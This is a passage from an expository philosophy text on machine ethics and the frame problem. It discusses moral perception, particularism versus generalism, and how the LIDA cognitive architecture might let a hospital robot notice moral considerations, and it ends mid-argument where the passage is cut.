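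Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, accepts that emotions can help within a known context, as one kind of heuristic among others, but they aren't enough even there. Most people never consider taking a private helicopter to work because they can't afford it, not because they wouldn't enjoy it. In the laboratory, Damasio's patients found reasonable solutions to moral, social and practical problems that didn't involve them personally, so somatic markers can't be necessary for every kind of practical reasoning. Feelings also don't settle what people value, since people give up cigarettes they enjoy and pay to see films that frighten them.

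Ransom thinks emotions don't help people recognize the context. A knife is useful to someone making supper but alarming in the hand of an attacker. Charles Darwin observed that soup in a beard is disgusting, though neither soup nor a beard is disgusting by itself. Since the feeling depends on the situation, a person would have to recognize the situation before the right feeling could guide them. A rabbit does flee from a hawk whatever it was doing before, but Ransom replies that few things have such a constant meaning for people, and that such a reflex isn't the flexible intelligence that needs explaining.

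This argument is strong against a theory in which emotions identify the context by themselves, but weaker against a workspace, where the feeling and the interpretation can develop together and neither has to be complete before the other begins. Suppose a guest walks into a kitchen and sees the host holding a knife. A slight unease wins the first broadcast. One specialist then contributes the host's smile, another contributes the onions on the cutting board, and the unease fades. Ransom objects that whatever supplements the emotions would identify the context on its own, but here the unease helped by prompting the specialists to process the host's face and the board.

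The same process can also go wrong. A guest who arrives frightened may find the smile sinister, become more frightened, and end up just as sure that the host is dangerous. More experience of kitchens might correct this, as better training might correct a robot. But the calmer interpretation is right because the host is chopping onions and means no harm. If the host were about to attack, that interpretation would be wrong however many times it was broadcast.

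## Morally relevant features and the difficulty of listing them

In a moral decision, the bids that should win are those that present morally relevant features. A morally relevant feature is a fact about a situation that counts morally for or against an action, such as the fact that a stranger is in pain or that you promised to be home by six. The colour of the stranger's coat usually isn't morally relevant, though it would matter a great deal if a search party had no other description of the stranger. If designers could list every such feature, they could build a specialist for each and check its bids against the list. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could write that list. The question didn't arise for the first programs in machine ethics, because people gave each one a short list of features.

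### Noticing, weighing and acting

*Moral perception and particularity* (1994), a chapter by the philosopher Lawrence Blum, is about noticing what matters morally, which comes before any decision. In a case like one of Blum's, Joan and John are sitting on a crowded train, and a woman is standing near them with a heavy shopping bag in each hand. Joan sees that the woman is struggling. John could say, if asked, that the woman has two bags, but her discomfort doesn't strike him.

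Joan has noticed a morally relevant feature, but she still has to weigh it against others, such as her own sore knee and the old man further along who may need the seat more. Then she has to act, and she may be too shy to do so even after deciding that she should.

John's failure is easy to overlook because nothing in his reasoning goes wrong. He may sincerely believe that people should give up their seats to those who need them more, and he might jump up if Joan nudged him. Blum argues that good principles and skill at deliberation "may be for naught" in someone who doesn't perceive that a situation is a moral one. Blum also thinks moral philosophers neglected this kind of perception because they concentrated on rules, choices and obligations.

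The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) likewise treats recognizing moral considerations as a separate task. Its example is a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. Before the student could compare the two claims on him, he had to recognize that they were important in a way that eating French cheese and wearing a uniform were not. He could do this without having a principle about mothers or patriotism.

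The tasks affect one another. Aristotle held that cowards overestimate dangers and rash people underestimate them, so a person's motives can distort what they notice. Weighing can also prompt someone to look again, as when Joan checks whether the woman is about to get off. But a person or machine can be good at one task and bad at another. Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010), in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, observe that debates in ethics often centre on how to rank conflicting duties, although values also shape many quick choices made without deliberation. In a puzzle about conflicting duties, the relevant features have already been picked out. The medicine robot at the grieving family's door has to pick them out itself, and a better method of ranking duties would not help it do that.

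### Why the list may have no end

Some medieval Catholic thinkers tried to cover every feature of an action by asking who did it and to whom, where, when, why, how and by what means. Complete answers would include all the morally relevant features, but someone would still have to sort them from the irrelevant ones, as Dennett's third robot tried to do.

The philosopher Bernard Gert instead listed only the features that bear on whether to allow someone to break a moral rule. One is whether the person would break the rule intentionally or only knowingly. Philosophers who think this distinction has no moral importance would leave it off the list. So a list of morally relevant features depends at least partly on a moral theory.

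Jonathan Dancy has a more radical reason for doubt, called holism about reasons. On this view, a fact that counts for an action in one setting may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. That the remark is funny may be a good reason to make it among friends and a reason to keep quiet at a funeral. Other facts in the setting determine which:

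- An enabler allows the fact to count. The joke's being funny is a reason to tell it only if the audience will appreciate it.
- A defeater stops the fact from counting. If the joke is also offensive, its being funny may be no reason at all, and not merely a reason that something else outweighs.
- An intensifier makes the fact count for more, as when the mood is gloomier than it needs to be and a joke would lift it.

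An enabler need not be a reason for anything by itself. A machine therefore has to notice both the facts that count for or against an action and the facts that determine whether those facts count as reasons.

A list of morally relevant features could quickly become unmanageably long. Suppose a designer describes situations with 20 facts, each either present or absent. Any one fact can occur with 2¹⁹ = 524,288 combinations of the others. If its moral force could differ in each combination, the designer would need about 10.5 million entries to cover all 20 facts, even assuming they are the right ones.

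Dancy also argued that people cannot foresee the exceptions. *Moral Artifacts* (Jun Kyung You, 2019) retells the case of a man who hits a woman with his car, then visits her in hospital and pays for special care. We approve of what he does, but not in a second version, where he does the same things to seduce her away from her partner. The second version is easy to judge once someone describes it. But when we approved of the first man, we were not relying on a belief that he had no plans to seduce her, because the possibility had not crossed our minds. A principle that excluded seduction would still have to exclude visits meant to stop the woman from suing, and so on. Taking more trouble over the visits also makes them look better in the first version but worse in the second.

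Dancy argues for moral particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on a supply of general principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy calls principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person would not need. Dancy once said that such a person has a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters. That may be a fair description of some wise people, but an engineer couldn't build a machine from it. In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, a symposium with Richard Holton, Garrett Cullity describes a weak particularism, on which some considerations count in favour of an act in one setting and against it in another, while others always count the same way. On that view, a designer could at least list the constant ones.

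### How a generalist can answer

W. D. Ross gave generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, an attractive model in 1930. He proposed a short list of duties: to keep promises, make up for past wrongs, return favours, distribute benefits justly, help others, improve oneself and avoid harming anyone. Each duty always carries some weight, but another may outweigh it, and Ross offered no exceptionless rule for settling conflicts between them. He did not claim that the list was complete.

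A list this short is easier to write but harder to apply. It can cover the grieving family, since bursting in on them would be a harm, but the robot still has to recognize that rolling quietly through a room can be a harm, and the word "harm" on a list is little help with that. The designer could add more concrete entries that are easier to detect, such as "people in mourning", but a list of concrete entries is far more likely to leave something out.

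Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge answer holism more directly, arguing that reasons can vary with context and still follow a pattern that someone could write down. As they read Kant, he thought that the prospect of making someone happy counts in favour of an action if pursuing that happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise doesn't count at all. The force of happiness then varies from case to case, but one principle covers every case. In the example with 20 facts, if the force of each fact depended on only three others, the designer would need eight entries per fact (2³), or 160 in all, instead of 10.5 million.

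McKeever and Ridge also argue that there must be such a pattern. People with practical wisdom can judge new cases reliably, and McKeever and Ridge think this would be impossible unless only a finite number of considerations could be reasons, and a finite number of enablers and defeaters affected them in regular ways. Some of their opponents reply that people gain knowledge in other fields without relying on principles. People may also be less reliable than the argument assumes. In experiments, even professional philosophers' verdicts on imaginary cases shifted with the order in which they read them. Perhaps nobody is a perfectly wise judge, in which case there is less reliability to explain.

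Even if the argument succeeds, a finite set of principles could be very long. The philosopher Marcello Guarini, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, emphasizes what he calls surveyable standards, which are limited in length and complexity. A set of principles with ten million clauses would satisfy McKeever and Ridge, but nobody could write or check it.

Another way to protect principles from exceptions is to build a reservation into them. Richard Holton suggested that "lying is wrong" really means that if an action is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong. The added clause means that nothing else in the situation brings in a principle that overrides this one. This makes the principle much harder to refute, but anyone applying it has to know that nothing else matters, which is the relevance problem again. Reiter's axioms for the painted block relied on a similar assumption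 of completeness.

Generalists can accept much of this if they distinguish standards from guides. A standard explains why an action is right, while a guide helps someone choose. "Buy low and sell high" defines success on the stock market but is useless as advice, and "have a diversified portfolio" is better. Morality might have an exceptionless standard that nobody could use to notice what matters. A robot's designers need guides, so they could agree with the generalist about morality and still face the particularist's difficulty in practice. They still have a practical reason to prefer principles, because hospital staff will want to be able to predict what the robot does. According to a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it is easier to predict what follows from a set of principles than from reasons that can reverse direction.

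### Rules of moral salience

Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, proposed that people rely on "rules of moral salience", which are something between principles and a bare ability. Kant's test for an action applies to the agent's maxim, a statement of what the agent intends to do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. Herman pointed out that the test can work only if the maxim already mentions what is morally important about the action. A thief who describes the theft as "picking up a wallet" leaves out the fact that the wallet belongs to someone else, so the test can't take it into account. People therefore need some moral knowledge before they start to reason, and the rules of moral salience provide it.

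Children learn these rules gradually. They learn that hurting people, deceiving them and taking their things call for attention, and later they see scenes in those terms without having to work it out. The rules mark the features that need moral thought, but people still have to think about what to do. On this account, Joan has learned to see a strained face and two heavy bags as signs of someone in need, while John hasn't learned this or has learned it badly.

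Philosophers dispute whether such patterns are rules. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, offers a limited defence of the particularist view that rules play no essential role in perceiving moral properties. For a designer, where the patterns come from matters more than whether they are called rules. They resemble specialists in a workspace, because each responds to one kind of thing and brings it to attention. On Herman's account, noticing can be taught, but a community teaches what it has learned to care about, and it can be wrong. People brought up where nobody objected to the humiliation of servants could have a full set of such patterns and still see nothing wrong when a servant is humiliated at dinner.

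### From the frame problem to the nature of morality

Horgan and Timmons (2009), in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?*, use the difficulty of finding what is relevant as evidence about morality itself. They start from the computational theory of mind, which Fodor helped to found. They argue that the persistence of the frame problem has lessons about human thought, and that these lessons favour two claims about morality. One is that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture moral normativity, meaning what people morally ought to do and why. The other is that people could master morality even if no such principles captured it. The steps in between can be reconstructed like this:

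1. If human thought worked by program-like rules over representations, those rules would have to pick out what is relevant in any situation.
2. After decades of trying, nobody has found rules that do this, and the reason seems to be that relevance depends on context in an open-ended way.
3. People do pick out what is relevant, so they probably don't do it by following such rules.
4. Moral judgment depends on picking out what is relevant.
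5. So people can probably master morality without exceptionless general principles.
6. If they can, their success is no reason to believe that such principles exist, and the open-ended way in which relevance depends on context is a reason to doubt it.
7. So exceptionless general principles probably cannot capture all of morality.

Horgan and Timmons say that the lessons of the frame problem bode well for their two claims, which is weaker than saying that the lessons prove them. A generalist can dispute their argument at several points.

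The failure of proposed moral rules doesn't show that the mind works without rules. Fodor drew a similar conclusion, but his argument showed at most that researchers lacked a mechanism. The kind of rule also matters. A neural network updates its units by exact mathematical rules, but none of these has to refer to promises or pain. So a mind could be entirely computational without containing a single moral principle. This supports Horgan and Timmons's claim about mastery, but it weakens any argument that relies on thought not being computation.

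A generalist can also accept the claim about mastery without giving up moral principles. McKeever and Ridge compare moral perception to hearing that a sentence is ungrammatical. Speakers hear the error at once, without consulting a rule, and most could not state the rule, but grammar may still be a system of rules. Similarly, people might recognize cruelty by a skill that no one can write down, and an exceptionless principle might still explain why all those cases are wrong.

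Utilitarians have the clearest reply to this argument. On the simplest version of utilitarianism, an action is right if and only if no alternative would produce more total happiness. This is a single principle without exceptions. Almost anything may bear on how much happiness an action will produce, so finding the right action is as hard as Horgan and Timmons's argument requires, but that difficulty doesn't change the principle. In the terms used for the relevance problem, their evidence mostly concerns the computational question of how a mind finds what is relevant, while their conclusion about morality answers the epistemological question of what makes it relevant. The sixth step, the weakest in the argument, has to connect the two.

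Their stronger claim, about mastery, is the one with consequences for machines. If people find moral considerations without deriving them from principles, giving a machine the correct principles would not enable it to find those considerations.

### What a moral theory would have to search

Wallach and colleagues reach a similar result from engineering. In their terms, a top-down approach to machine ethics starts from a moral theory or a set of rules and designs a program to apply it, while a bottom-up approach relies on learning, development or simulated evolution. They say that every top-down theory is "susceptible to some version of the frame problem", and they give three sources of the computational load: the need to know about human psychology, the need to know the effects of actions, and the difficulty of estimating whether the initial information is sufficient. They don't work through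 an example, but the medicine robot can serve as one.

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics are the simplest case. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey orders unless that breaks the first law, and protect itself unless that breaks either of the others. The robot has an order to deliver its medicines on time, so it must go through the family's room unless doing so would cause harm. If it can make ten different movements, there are 300 people in the building, and it distinguishes five kinds of harm, it has 10 × 300 × 5 = 15,000 possibilities to check. A computer could check them in an instant if it already knew whether each harm would occur. But the robot needs to understand psychology to tell that an intrusion would distress the family, and it needs to know how a detour would affect the waiting patient. The clause about inaction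 makes the problem harder, because the harms that the robot could prevent extend beyond the hospital.

A Kantian robot would have to state its maxim and ask whether everyone could act on it. "I will take the shortest route when I carry medicines" passes easily, but "I will drive through a room where people are mourning in order to save two minutes" may not. The test does not determine which of these descriptions to use, which is Herman's point. With 20 facts on record, the maxim could mention any of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets of facts. After choosing one, the robot would also need to work out what the world would be like if everyone acted that way, which requires knowledge of psychology and of the effects of actions.

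A utilitarian robot would calculate, for each action a, the value

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × Σᵢ uᵢ(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the robot does a, and uᵢ(o) is how well off person i would be in that outcome. If ten things can happen at each of six stages, every route has a million outcomes. With three routes and 300 people, the robot needs 900 million estimates of welfare. It might seem that such a robot never has to notice a moral issue, because every choice is the same sum. But someone has to decide which effects go into the outcomes. If they include only delays and collisions, the robot will compute the sum correctly and still disturb the family.

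John Stuart Mill conceded that people generally cannot do such calculations, and recommended following rules learned from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral reasoning points out that an agent who follows this advice must recognize when the usual rules lead astray. The robot's rules about schedules and collisions are of this kind, and following them on the night of the death would lead it astray.

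Wallach and colleagues describe all this as computational load, which fits the large numbers, since faster computers and better search could reduce that load. But more calculation can't settle whether the initial information is sufficient, because calculating from an incomplete description won't reveal what it omits. The robot could look for more information, but it would need some idea of what might be missing and whether finding it would be worth the delay.

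### Features that people supplied

This doubt did not arise for early programs in machine ethics, because their designers kept to narrow tasks and described each case in advance. Wallach and colleagues name three of these projects and call the resulting systems rudimentary. One was by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleagues, one by Bruce McLaren, and one by Guarini.

The Andersons built on Ross's idea of duties that can outweigh one another. *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007) describes their medical program, which deals with a patient who refuses treatment. A health worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program receives scores from −2 to +2 for how far each option satisfies or violates each of three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic that would save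 his life because he has an irrational fear of medicines. Trying again might score −1 for autonomy and +2 for each of the other duties, while accepting his refusal might score +1 for autonomy and −2 for each of the others.

The program learned from ethicists' verdicts on four such cases and produced a principle that gave the right answer in the other 14 cases of that type. Under this principle, the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm at all, or severely violate the duty to do good. Nobody had stated this principle before, so the program did contribute to weighing the duties. But a person had to see that the man was afraid, judge that his fear made the refusal less than fully autonomous, and encode that judgment as −1 and +1.

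McLaren's programs worked with cases instead of duties. Truth-Teller compares two situations in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth, and lists the reasons they share and the reasons they don't. SIROCCO takes a new problem in engineering ethics and retrieves earlier cases and sections of the profession's code that may bear on it. Much like MAC/FAC, it makes a quick comparison first and then a structural one. It also has the weakness that critics found in models of analogy, since people had to rewrite every case in a limited vocabulary of actors, actions and events before the program could compare them. This dependence on people is less of a fault because McLaren meant the programs to assist them, not to make decisions for them.

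Guarini trained a small neural network to classify actions as permissible or impermissible. It receives each case one phrase at a time, and the phrases cover two people (Jack and Jill), two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. The network has 24 hidden units between input and output, and another 24 that store the hidden units' previous state so that it can relate each phrase to earlier ones. Guarini used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing. The network trained much better when it had to classify each case at every stage of the description than when it did so only at the end.

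Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion that neural networks could show how people learn right from wrong without principles. His network contained no moral rules, and nobody specified which cases were similar, but it still placed similar cases close together. Guarini found that contributory standards best described its behaviour. Under these standards, a feature such as killing always counts towards the same verdict, though its weight can vary. This counts against Dancy's more radical view.

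Guarini's experiment is limited because the network could respond to only 18 phrases. Guarini had already decided that a case consists of who did what to whom, why and with what result. The experiment can show that a fixed set of features combines in an orderly way, but not whether the set of features that might matter is fixed, which is where McKeever and Ridge disagree with Dancy.

| System | What people supplied | What the program worked out |
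|---|---|---|
| The Andersons' medical program | Three duties, two options, and a score for each duty under each option | A principle for when to challenge a patient's refusal |
| McLaren's Truth-Teller and SIROCCO | Every case, rewritten in a limited vocabulary | Which cases, reasons and sections of the code are comparable |
| Guarini's network | 18 phrases, and the correct verdict on each training case | How the phrases combine into a verdict on new cases |

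All three would be useless at the family's door until somebody entered a score for intrusion, a transcript of the scene or a phrase for grief, and that person would already have noticed what the robot missed. Wallach and colleagues wanted an artificial agent to notice such things itself, and used LIDA's attention codelets for this. These are small programs that each search for one kind of content.

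## How a LIDA agent would notice a moral consideration

LIDA is a design for a whole mind, from sensing to action. Franklin and his colleagues based it on global workspace theory and developed it with Baars's help. It extends IDA, a program that found new postings for US Navy sailors, mainly by adding several kinds of learning. In *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* (2007), Wallach liked the design because it left room for both feelings and rules. Wallach and Allen then worked with Franklin on how a LIDA agent might make moral decisions. They described the result in chapter 11 of Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) and most fully in the 2010 article. *Consciousness and Ethics* (Wallach, Allen and Franklin, 2011) returns to the design to examine what consciousness contributes to moral decisions.

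Wallach and colleagues had the modest aim of giving an agent a practical way to consider as much "ethically relevant information" as it can before it has to act. They did not promise a perfect utilitarian or Kantian, or an agent that never misses anything, so they avoided the impossible standard that makes the relevance problem look insoluble. They also defined moral decisions broadly. In the 2011 article, any choice is a moral one if concern for its effects on others influences it.

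In the interview *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, Allen explained why some machines have to notice moral considerations for themselves. Designers may be able to foresee every situation and choose the right responses beforehand in a closed setting with few options, but they can't in an open one, so the machine has to detect the ethically relevant features and choose accordingly. According to Wallach and colleagues, this means the agent must recognize that a situation is morally significant, separate essential from inessential information, judge whether it has enough information, and work out what others intend, all before the time to act runs out.

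Peter Danielson's review of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions the choice to start from a model of human thought, when a simpler design might have been enough. Danielson suggests that a morality for one special-purpose kind of robot may be easier to build than a general human one, and that designers can sometimes avoid moral problems by keeping machines away from people. A lift, for example, has its own shaft, so it never has to choose which person to hit. A hospital could likewise give its robots a separate corridor, but a robot that shares rooms with patients would still have to notice what matters to them.

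### One cycle at the family's door

Suppose LIDA controlled the medicine robot, and its designers had built attention codelets for faces and voices that show distress. Wallach and colleagues expect a moral agent to need at least codelets of this kind. When the robot opens the door to the family's room, one cycle might go like this:

1. **Sensing.** Cameras and microphones supply raw data, and simple detectors pick out features such as edges, movement and the pitch of a voice.
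2. **Perceptual memory.** A network of linked nodes, inspired by the one in Copycat, uses these features to recognize people, a bed and the sound of crying. Each node has a base-level activation, which reflects how useful it has been in the past, and a current activation, which reflects how well it fits the present scene. The nodes whose total exceeds a threshold make up the percept.
3. **Cues to memory.** The percept enters a working area, where it brings back associated events, such as the time staff told the robot to wait outside the chapel.
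4. **A model of the situation.** Small programs called structure-building codelets combine the percept, the memories and whatever remains of the previous model. They might connect the crying with the motionless person in the bed.
5. **Attention.** Attention codelets search the model. The ones for distress gather the crying, the bowed heads and the memory of the chapel into a coalition. Another codelet gathers the clear path and the delivery schedule into a rival coalition.
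6. **Broadcast.** The stronger coalition wins, and its contents go out to the whole system. LIDA's designers call these contents conscious, but only in the sense that they play the part that conscious information plays in people.
7. **Action selection.** The main recipient is procedural memory, which stores templates for actions. Each template consists of a context, an action and an expected result. Those whose contexts fit the broadcast become candidates, and the system selects one, perhaps to stop and back away.

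The third step uses a working area that LIDA calls "the workspace", which is easy to confuse with the global workspace. The contents of this working area have not yet won the competition for broadcast, and only the winning coalition occupies the global workspace.

A cycle takes about 300 milliseconds. Five to ten cycles start every second, so two or three are often under way at once, at different stages. Only the broadcasts and the choices of action have to happen in sequence. Wallach and colleagues cite findings in neuroscience that fit this timing in people, but call none of them conclusive. For sudden dangers, such as a child running in front of the robot, LIDA has a faster route from perception to action that does not wait for a broadcast.

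LIDA divides the work differently from the inkblot example, where a single specialist both recognizes elephant shapes and bids. In LIDA, perceptual memory and the structure-building codelets do most of the recognizing, and an attention codelet can only pick out what the model already contains. A codelet for distress would miss the crying if perceptual memory had no node for it. Wallach and colleagues say it is particularly difficult to activate the right nodes from sensory input and to create nodes for new phenomena. In 2010 they suggested that small search programs or a neural network could connect the sensors to the nodes, but they thought neither would be easy to extend to a wide range of inputs.

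### Feelings and the strength of a coalition

The distress in the room still has to compete for attention with a clear path and a tight schedule, and in LIDA the outcome depends largely on feelings. Each feeling is a node in perceptual memory that is always positive or always negative, with a strength that varies from moment to moment. For example, a diver's distress at having held a breath too long is one node, and the relief of the next breath is another. A feeling node in a coalition adds to the coalition's activation, which determines how strongly the coalition competes.

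A simple sum with invented numbers shows the effect, though Wallach and colleagues don't give a formula. Suppose the coalition for the clear path has an activation of 0.50 and no feelings attached. The coalition for the family's distress has 0.30 from its codelets, too little to win. If a feeling of alarm at other people's suffering adds 0.40, the total is 0.70, so this coalition wins and the robot responds to the family next.

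Feelings also affect other parts of the cycle. They help bring back memories, which may have feelings of their own. After the broadcast, they strengthen any template for action whose context includes the same feeling. They can also change how the agent carries out an action, much as an angry person squeezes a drinks can harder.

Feelings give LIDA something like the common scale for bids that Shanahan and Baars left out. Wallach and colleagues admit that measuring positive and negative feelings on one scale may be simplistic. They also leave open whether a number that represents a feeling would have the full effect of the feeling.

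A common scale doesn't ensure that the right things score highly. An agent might come to associate negative feelings with anyone outside its own group, and so become prejudiced. Wallach and colleagues call the LIDA model "morally neutral" for this reason. They think an agent, like a young person, would need a lot of experience and learning to become sensitive to moral considerations.

The agent would learn some of this from the results of its own actions. Whenever LIDA selects an action, it also creates an attention codelet that looks for differences between the expected result and the actual one. If the robot expected to cross the room without disturbing anyone, and the family shouted at it, this codelet would bid strongly. The broadcast would then make the robot less likely to repeat the action. In the interview, Allen similarly says that a robot should reconsider actions that make people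 angry or sad, although it should not always give way. But the codelet compares only what the agent expected with what happened. If the robot had expected only to reach the far door without a collision, and did so, the codelet would find no difference, even though the family had shouted.

### Deliberating about a copied program

Wallach and colleagues think that people make almost all their decisions, including moral ones, within a single cycle. A new situation usually takes longer because no stored response fits it. For such cases, LIDA uses an idea from the psychologist William James, which Baars had already included in his theory. In 1890, James described decision-making as a contest among thoughts that propose an action, object to it or support it. For example, a thirsty person thinks of orange juice, then that it is too sweet, then of beer, then that it is too early for beer, and then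 that orange juice is more nutritious. When no further objection follows, the person drinks the juice. In LIDA, attention codelets do the proposing, objecting and supporting.

In the 2010 article's moral example, your employer has licensed Photoshop, an expensive image-editing program. After getting used to it at work, you feel an urge to copy it to your home computer.

A proposer codelet wins a broadcast with the idea of copying the program. This triggers a deliberation template, which writes the proposal into the working area and starts a timer. If the timer ran out before an objection arose, the proposal would go to action selection with such high activation that only a crisis could stop it. But an objector codelet soon wins a broadcast with the idea that copying would be stealing, and the timer stops. A supporter codelet then wins with the idea that you would use the program for work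 that benefits the company, and the timer restarts. The next objection is that you would also use it for personal projects, and the reply is that most of the use would be for work.

To keep this from going on forever, each codelet loses some activation each time it wins, and the timer gets a little shorter each time it restarts. Wallach and colleagues also planned a process to monitor the deliberation and end it if it went on too long, but nobody had implemented it. The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration. Each win halves a codelet's activation. Other matters, such as what to have for dinner, always have an activation of 0.32. The timer counts broadcasts.

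| Broadcast | Winning thought | Proposer | Objector | Supporter | Timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy the program | 0.60 | none yet | none yet | Starts at 5 |
| 2 | That would be stealing | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.72 | Stops |
| 3 | It would be for work | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.72 | Restarts at 4 |
| 4 | It would be for personal projects too | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.36 | Stops |
| 5 | It would be mostly for work | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 | Restarts at 3 |
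| 6 to 8 | Other matters | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Runs out |

With these numbers, the agent decides after eight broadcasts, or about one to one and a half seconds, to copy the program. If the objector lost only a tenth of its activation with each win, it would stop the timer after every restart, and the agent would turn to other matters without copying anything. Wallach and colleagues say that strong constraints, such as the one against killing, can have high activation because of their links to feelings like shame or fear. They expect strong objections to outlast weak proposals and force the agent to find better ones. Here, the agent might propose asking the company to pay for a second licence.

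An agent can also deliberate about imagined situations. Wallach and colleagues describe an architect who has to design a house for a wooded lot while saving as many trees as possible. The architect imagines different arrangements of rooms and evaluates each one, partly by moral criteria, before anyone cuts down a tree. LIDA would build such scenarios in its working area, and each could prompt objections. The medicine robot could therefore consider the family's distress before opening the door, as long as its imagined scene included the family.

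### How the rule against stealing comes up

Once the proposal to copy Photoshop is in the working area, it cues semantic memory, where the agent stores general knowledge. This retrieves the rule "thou shalt not steal" because the agent already associates copying with stealing. An objector codelet then forms a coalition with the message that copying Photoshop would be stealing. LIDA's long-term memory is designed to retrieve items by content and association, so an agent with ten thousand rules would not have to examine them one by one, the way Dennett's third robot examined implications.

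In 2007, Wallach suggested that rules might be attention codelets, which would require a new codelet for each new rule. By 2010, the rules were in memory and the codelets brought them to attention. This could greatly reduce the number of codelets an agent needs, because a single objector could serve all the rules by looking for any rule in the model that conflicts with the current proposal. Wallach and colleagues don't say how general their objectors are. The one in the example of the thirsty person seems to deal only with orange juice, while the one in the software example could be more general.

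However general the objector is, the rule comes up only because the agent associates copying with stealing. Someone who grew up exchanging copied games with friends might associate copying with generosity instead. That person could have the same rule in memory and never think of it when copying software. The example therefore explains how an agent can quickly retrieve a rule it has already connected with this kind of action, but not how it would notice a consideration it hadn't connected with the action.

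With practice, the agent no longer needs to deliberate. If it often applies the rule in similar situations, it may form a new node in perceptual memory, such as "don't copy software if you don't have a license for it", and link it to negative feelings. The node then becomes part of how the agent perceives a tempting situation, and it stops proposers from suggesting that the agent copy the software. This resembles how children acquire rules of moral salience on Herman's account.

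### The claim that nobody has to specify the considerations

The software example does not test a bolder claim that Wallach and colleagues make about codelets. In 2010 they called codelets "an indefinitely extensible framework" that could cover an ever larger share of what is relevant. In 2011 they wrote that thousands of codelets could search for morally relevant considerations, and that no one "needs to specify in advance the considerations influencing the situation" or how to evaluate a scenario.

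Designers can add codelets, like other workspace specialists, without changing the existing ones. Only one coalition wins each cycle, so an agent with two seconds to decide can broadcast at most about 20 of them. But a coalition can carry several considerations, because codelets that find related information can form one together.

The claim that no one needs to specify the considerations could mean that no one has to tell the agent which considerations are present in a particular situation. A codelet for distress could find the grieving family even if nobody had told the robot about that family or that room. The claim could also mean that no one has to think of the kind of consideration beforehand, so the robot could respond to grief even if its designers had never thought about distress.

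The first meaning fits the article better, because in the paragraph just before this statement Wallach and colleagues say that attention codelets sensitive to morally relevant information "would need to be designed". An agent would come closer to the second meaning if it could create its own codelets. In 2010 Wallach and colleagues envisaged a form of learning that would adjust the activation of attention codelets and create new ones, but they had not yet designed it.

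Wallach and colleagues also had not designed the moral codelets, and did not know whether these would differ much from codelets that search for concrete information, such as the position of a cup. A smile or a raised voice is fairly concrete, but unfairness or a broken promise may involve events that happened weeks apart, and the researchers don't explain how a codelet would detect either.

They do not set out their case as a formal argument. The reconstruction below separates what they say from what the argument also needs.

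| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1. An artificial moral agent should take in as much ethically relevant information as it can before it has to act. | Their stated aim |
| 2. Applying a moral theory from the top down is a poor way to do this, because it requires too much knowledge and computation. | Their criticism of top-down approaches |
| 3. Many attention codelets can search the agent's model of the situation at once, each for one kind of content. | Their description of LIDA |
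| 4. Designers can build codelets for morally relevant content and keep adding more. | Their proposal for future work |
| 5. The agent's model includes the facts that those codelets look for. | Reconstruction |
| 6. More important moral considerations usually produce stronger coalitions. | Reconstruction |
| 7. So the agent can take account of moral considerations in time, although nobody has specified which ones each situation involves. | Their claim, on its weaker reading |

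The codelets might have nothing to find without the fifth step, and without the sixth they might find a consideration that never affects what the agent does. Wallach and colleagues discuss both steps when they describe perception, feelings and learning, but they treat both as work still to be done.

By 2010, Franklin's group had implemented only parts of LIDA. The model had no theory of mind, meaning a way to represent what other people believe and intend, and its designers had put off language until the rest was running. Wallach and colleagues said that only building and testing a complete LIDA could show whether it had the judgment a moral agent needs. In a later Carnegie Council podcast, *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines with Colin Allen*, Wallach said that no one had seriously tried to build a machine that could make moral judgments until Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute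 for AI that gives moral verdicts on situations users describe in ordinary language. Colin Allen criticized Delphi's designers for relying on learning from examples alone, without the top-down reflection that he and Wallach had proposed to combine with it.

### The connection with Shanahan and Baars

A robot that noticed a family's grief while delivering medicines would show the ability to draw on an unexpected domain, which Shanahan and Baars wanted to explain. Wallach, Franklin and Allen do not cite Shanahan and Baars's argument in their 2010 or 2011 article, though they could be read as applying it to ethics. Both articles cite Shanahan's 2006 paper, *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, for another computer model based on Baars's theory.

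The 2010 article mentions the frame problem once, as a difficulty for top-down moral theories, and the 2011 article does not mention it by name. Wallach and colleagues do not say in either article that a global workspace solves the problem. They recommend codelets because designers can keep adding them and because they suit the messiness of moral decisions. Baars is the main link between the two proposals. He co-wrote the article on the frame problem, contributed to LIDA, and developed the theory that both proposals use.

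*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that machine ethics had not yet directly addressed how an ethical reasoning system gets the correct input. It contends that a robot also needs to solve the frame problem in moral domains and infer the beliefs and intentions of the people it works with. This argument supports the view that moral agents face the relevance problem, but it is not evidence that a workspace would solve it.

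To connect the two proposals, a reader has to supply an argument, which could take one premise from each:

1. A global workspace enables a mind to find relevant information from any domain in time to use it, as Shanahan and Baars argue.
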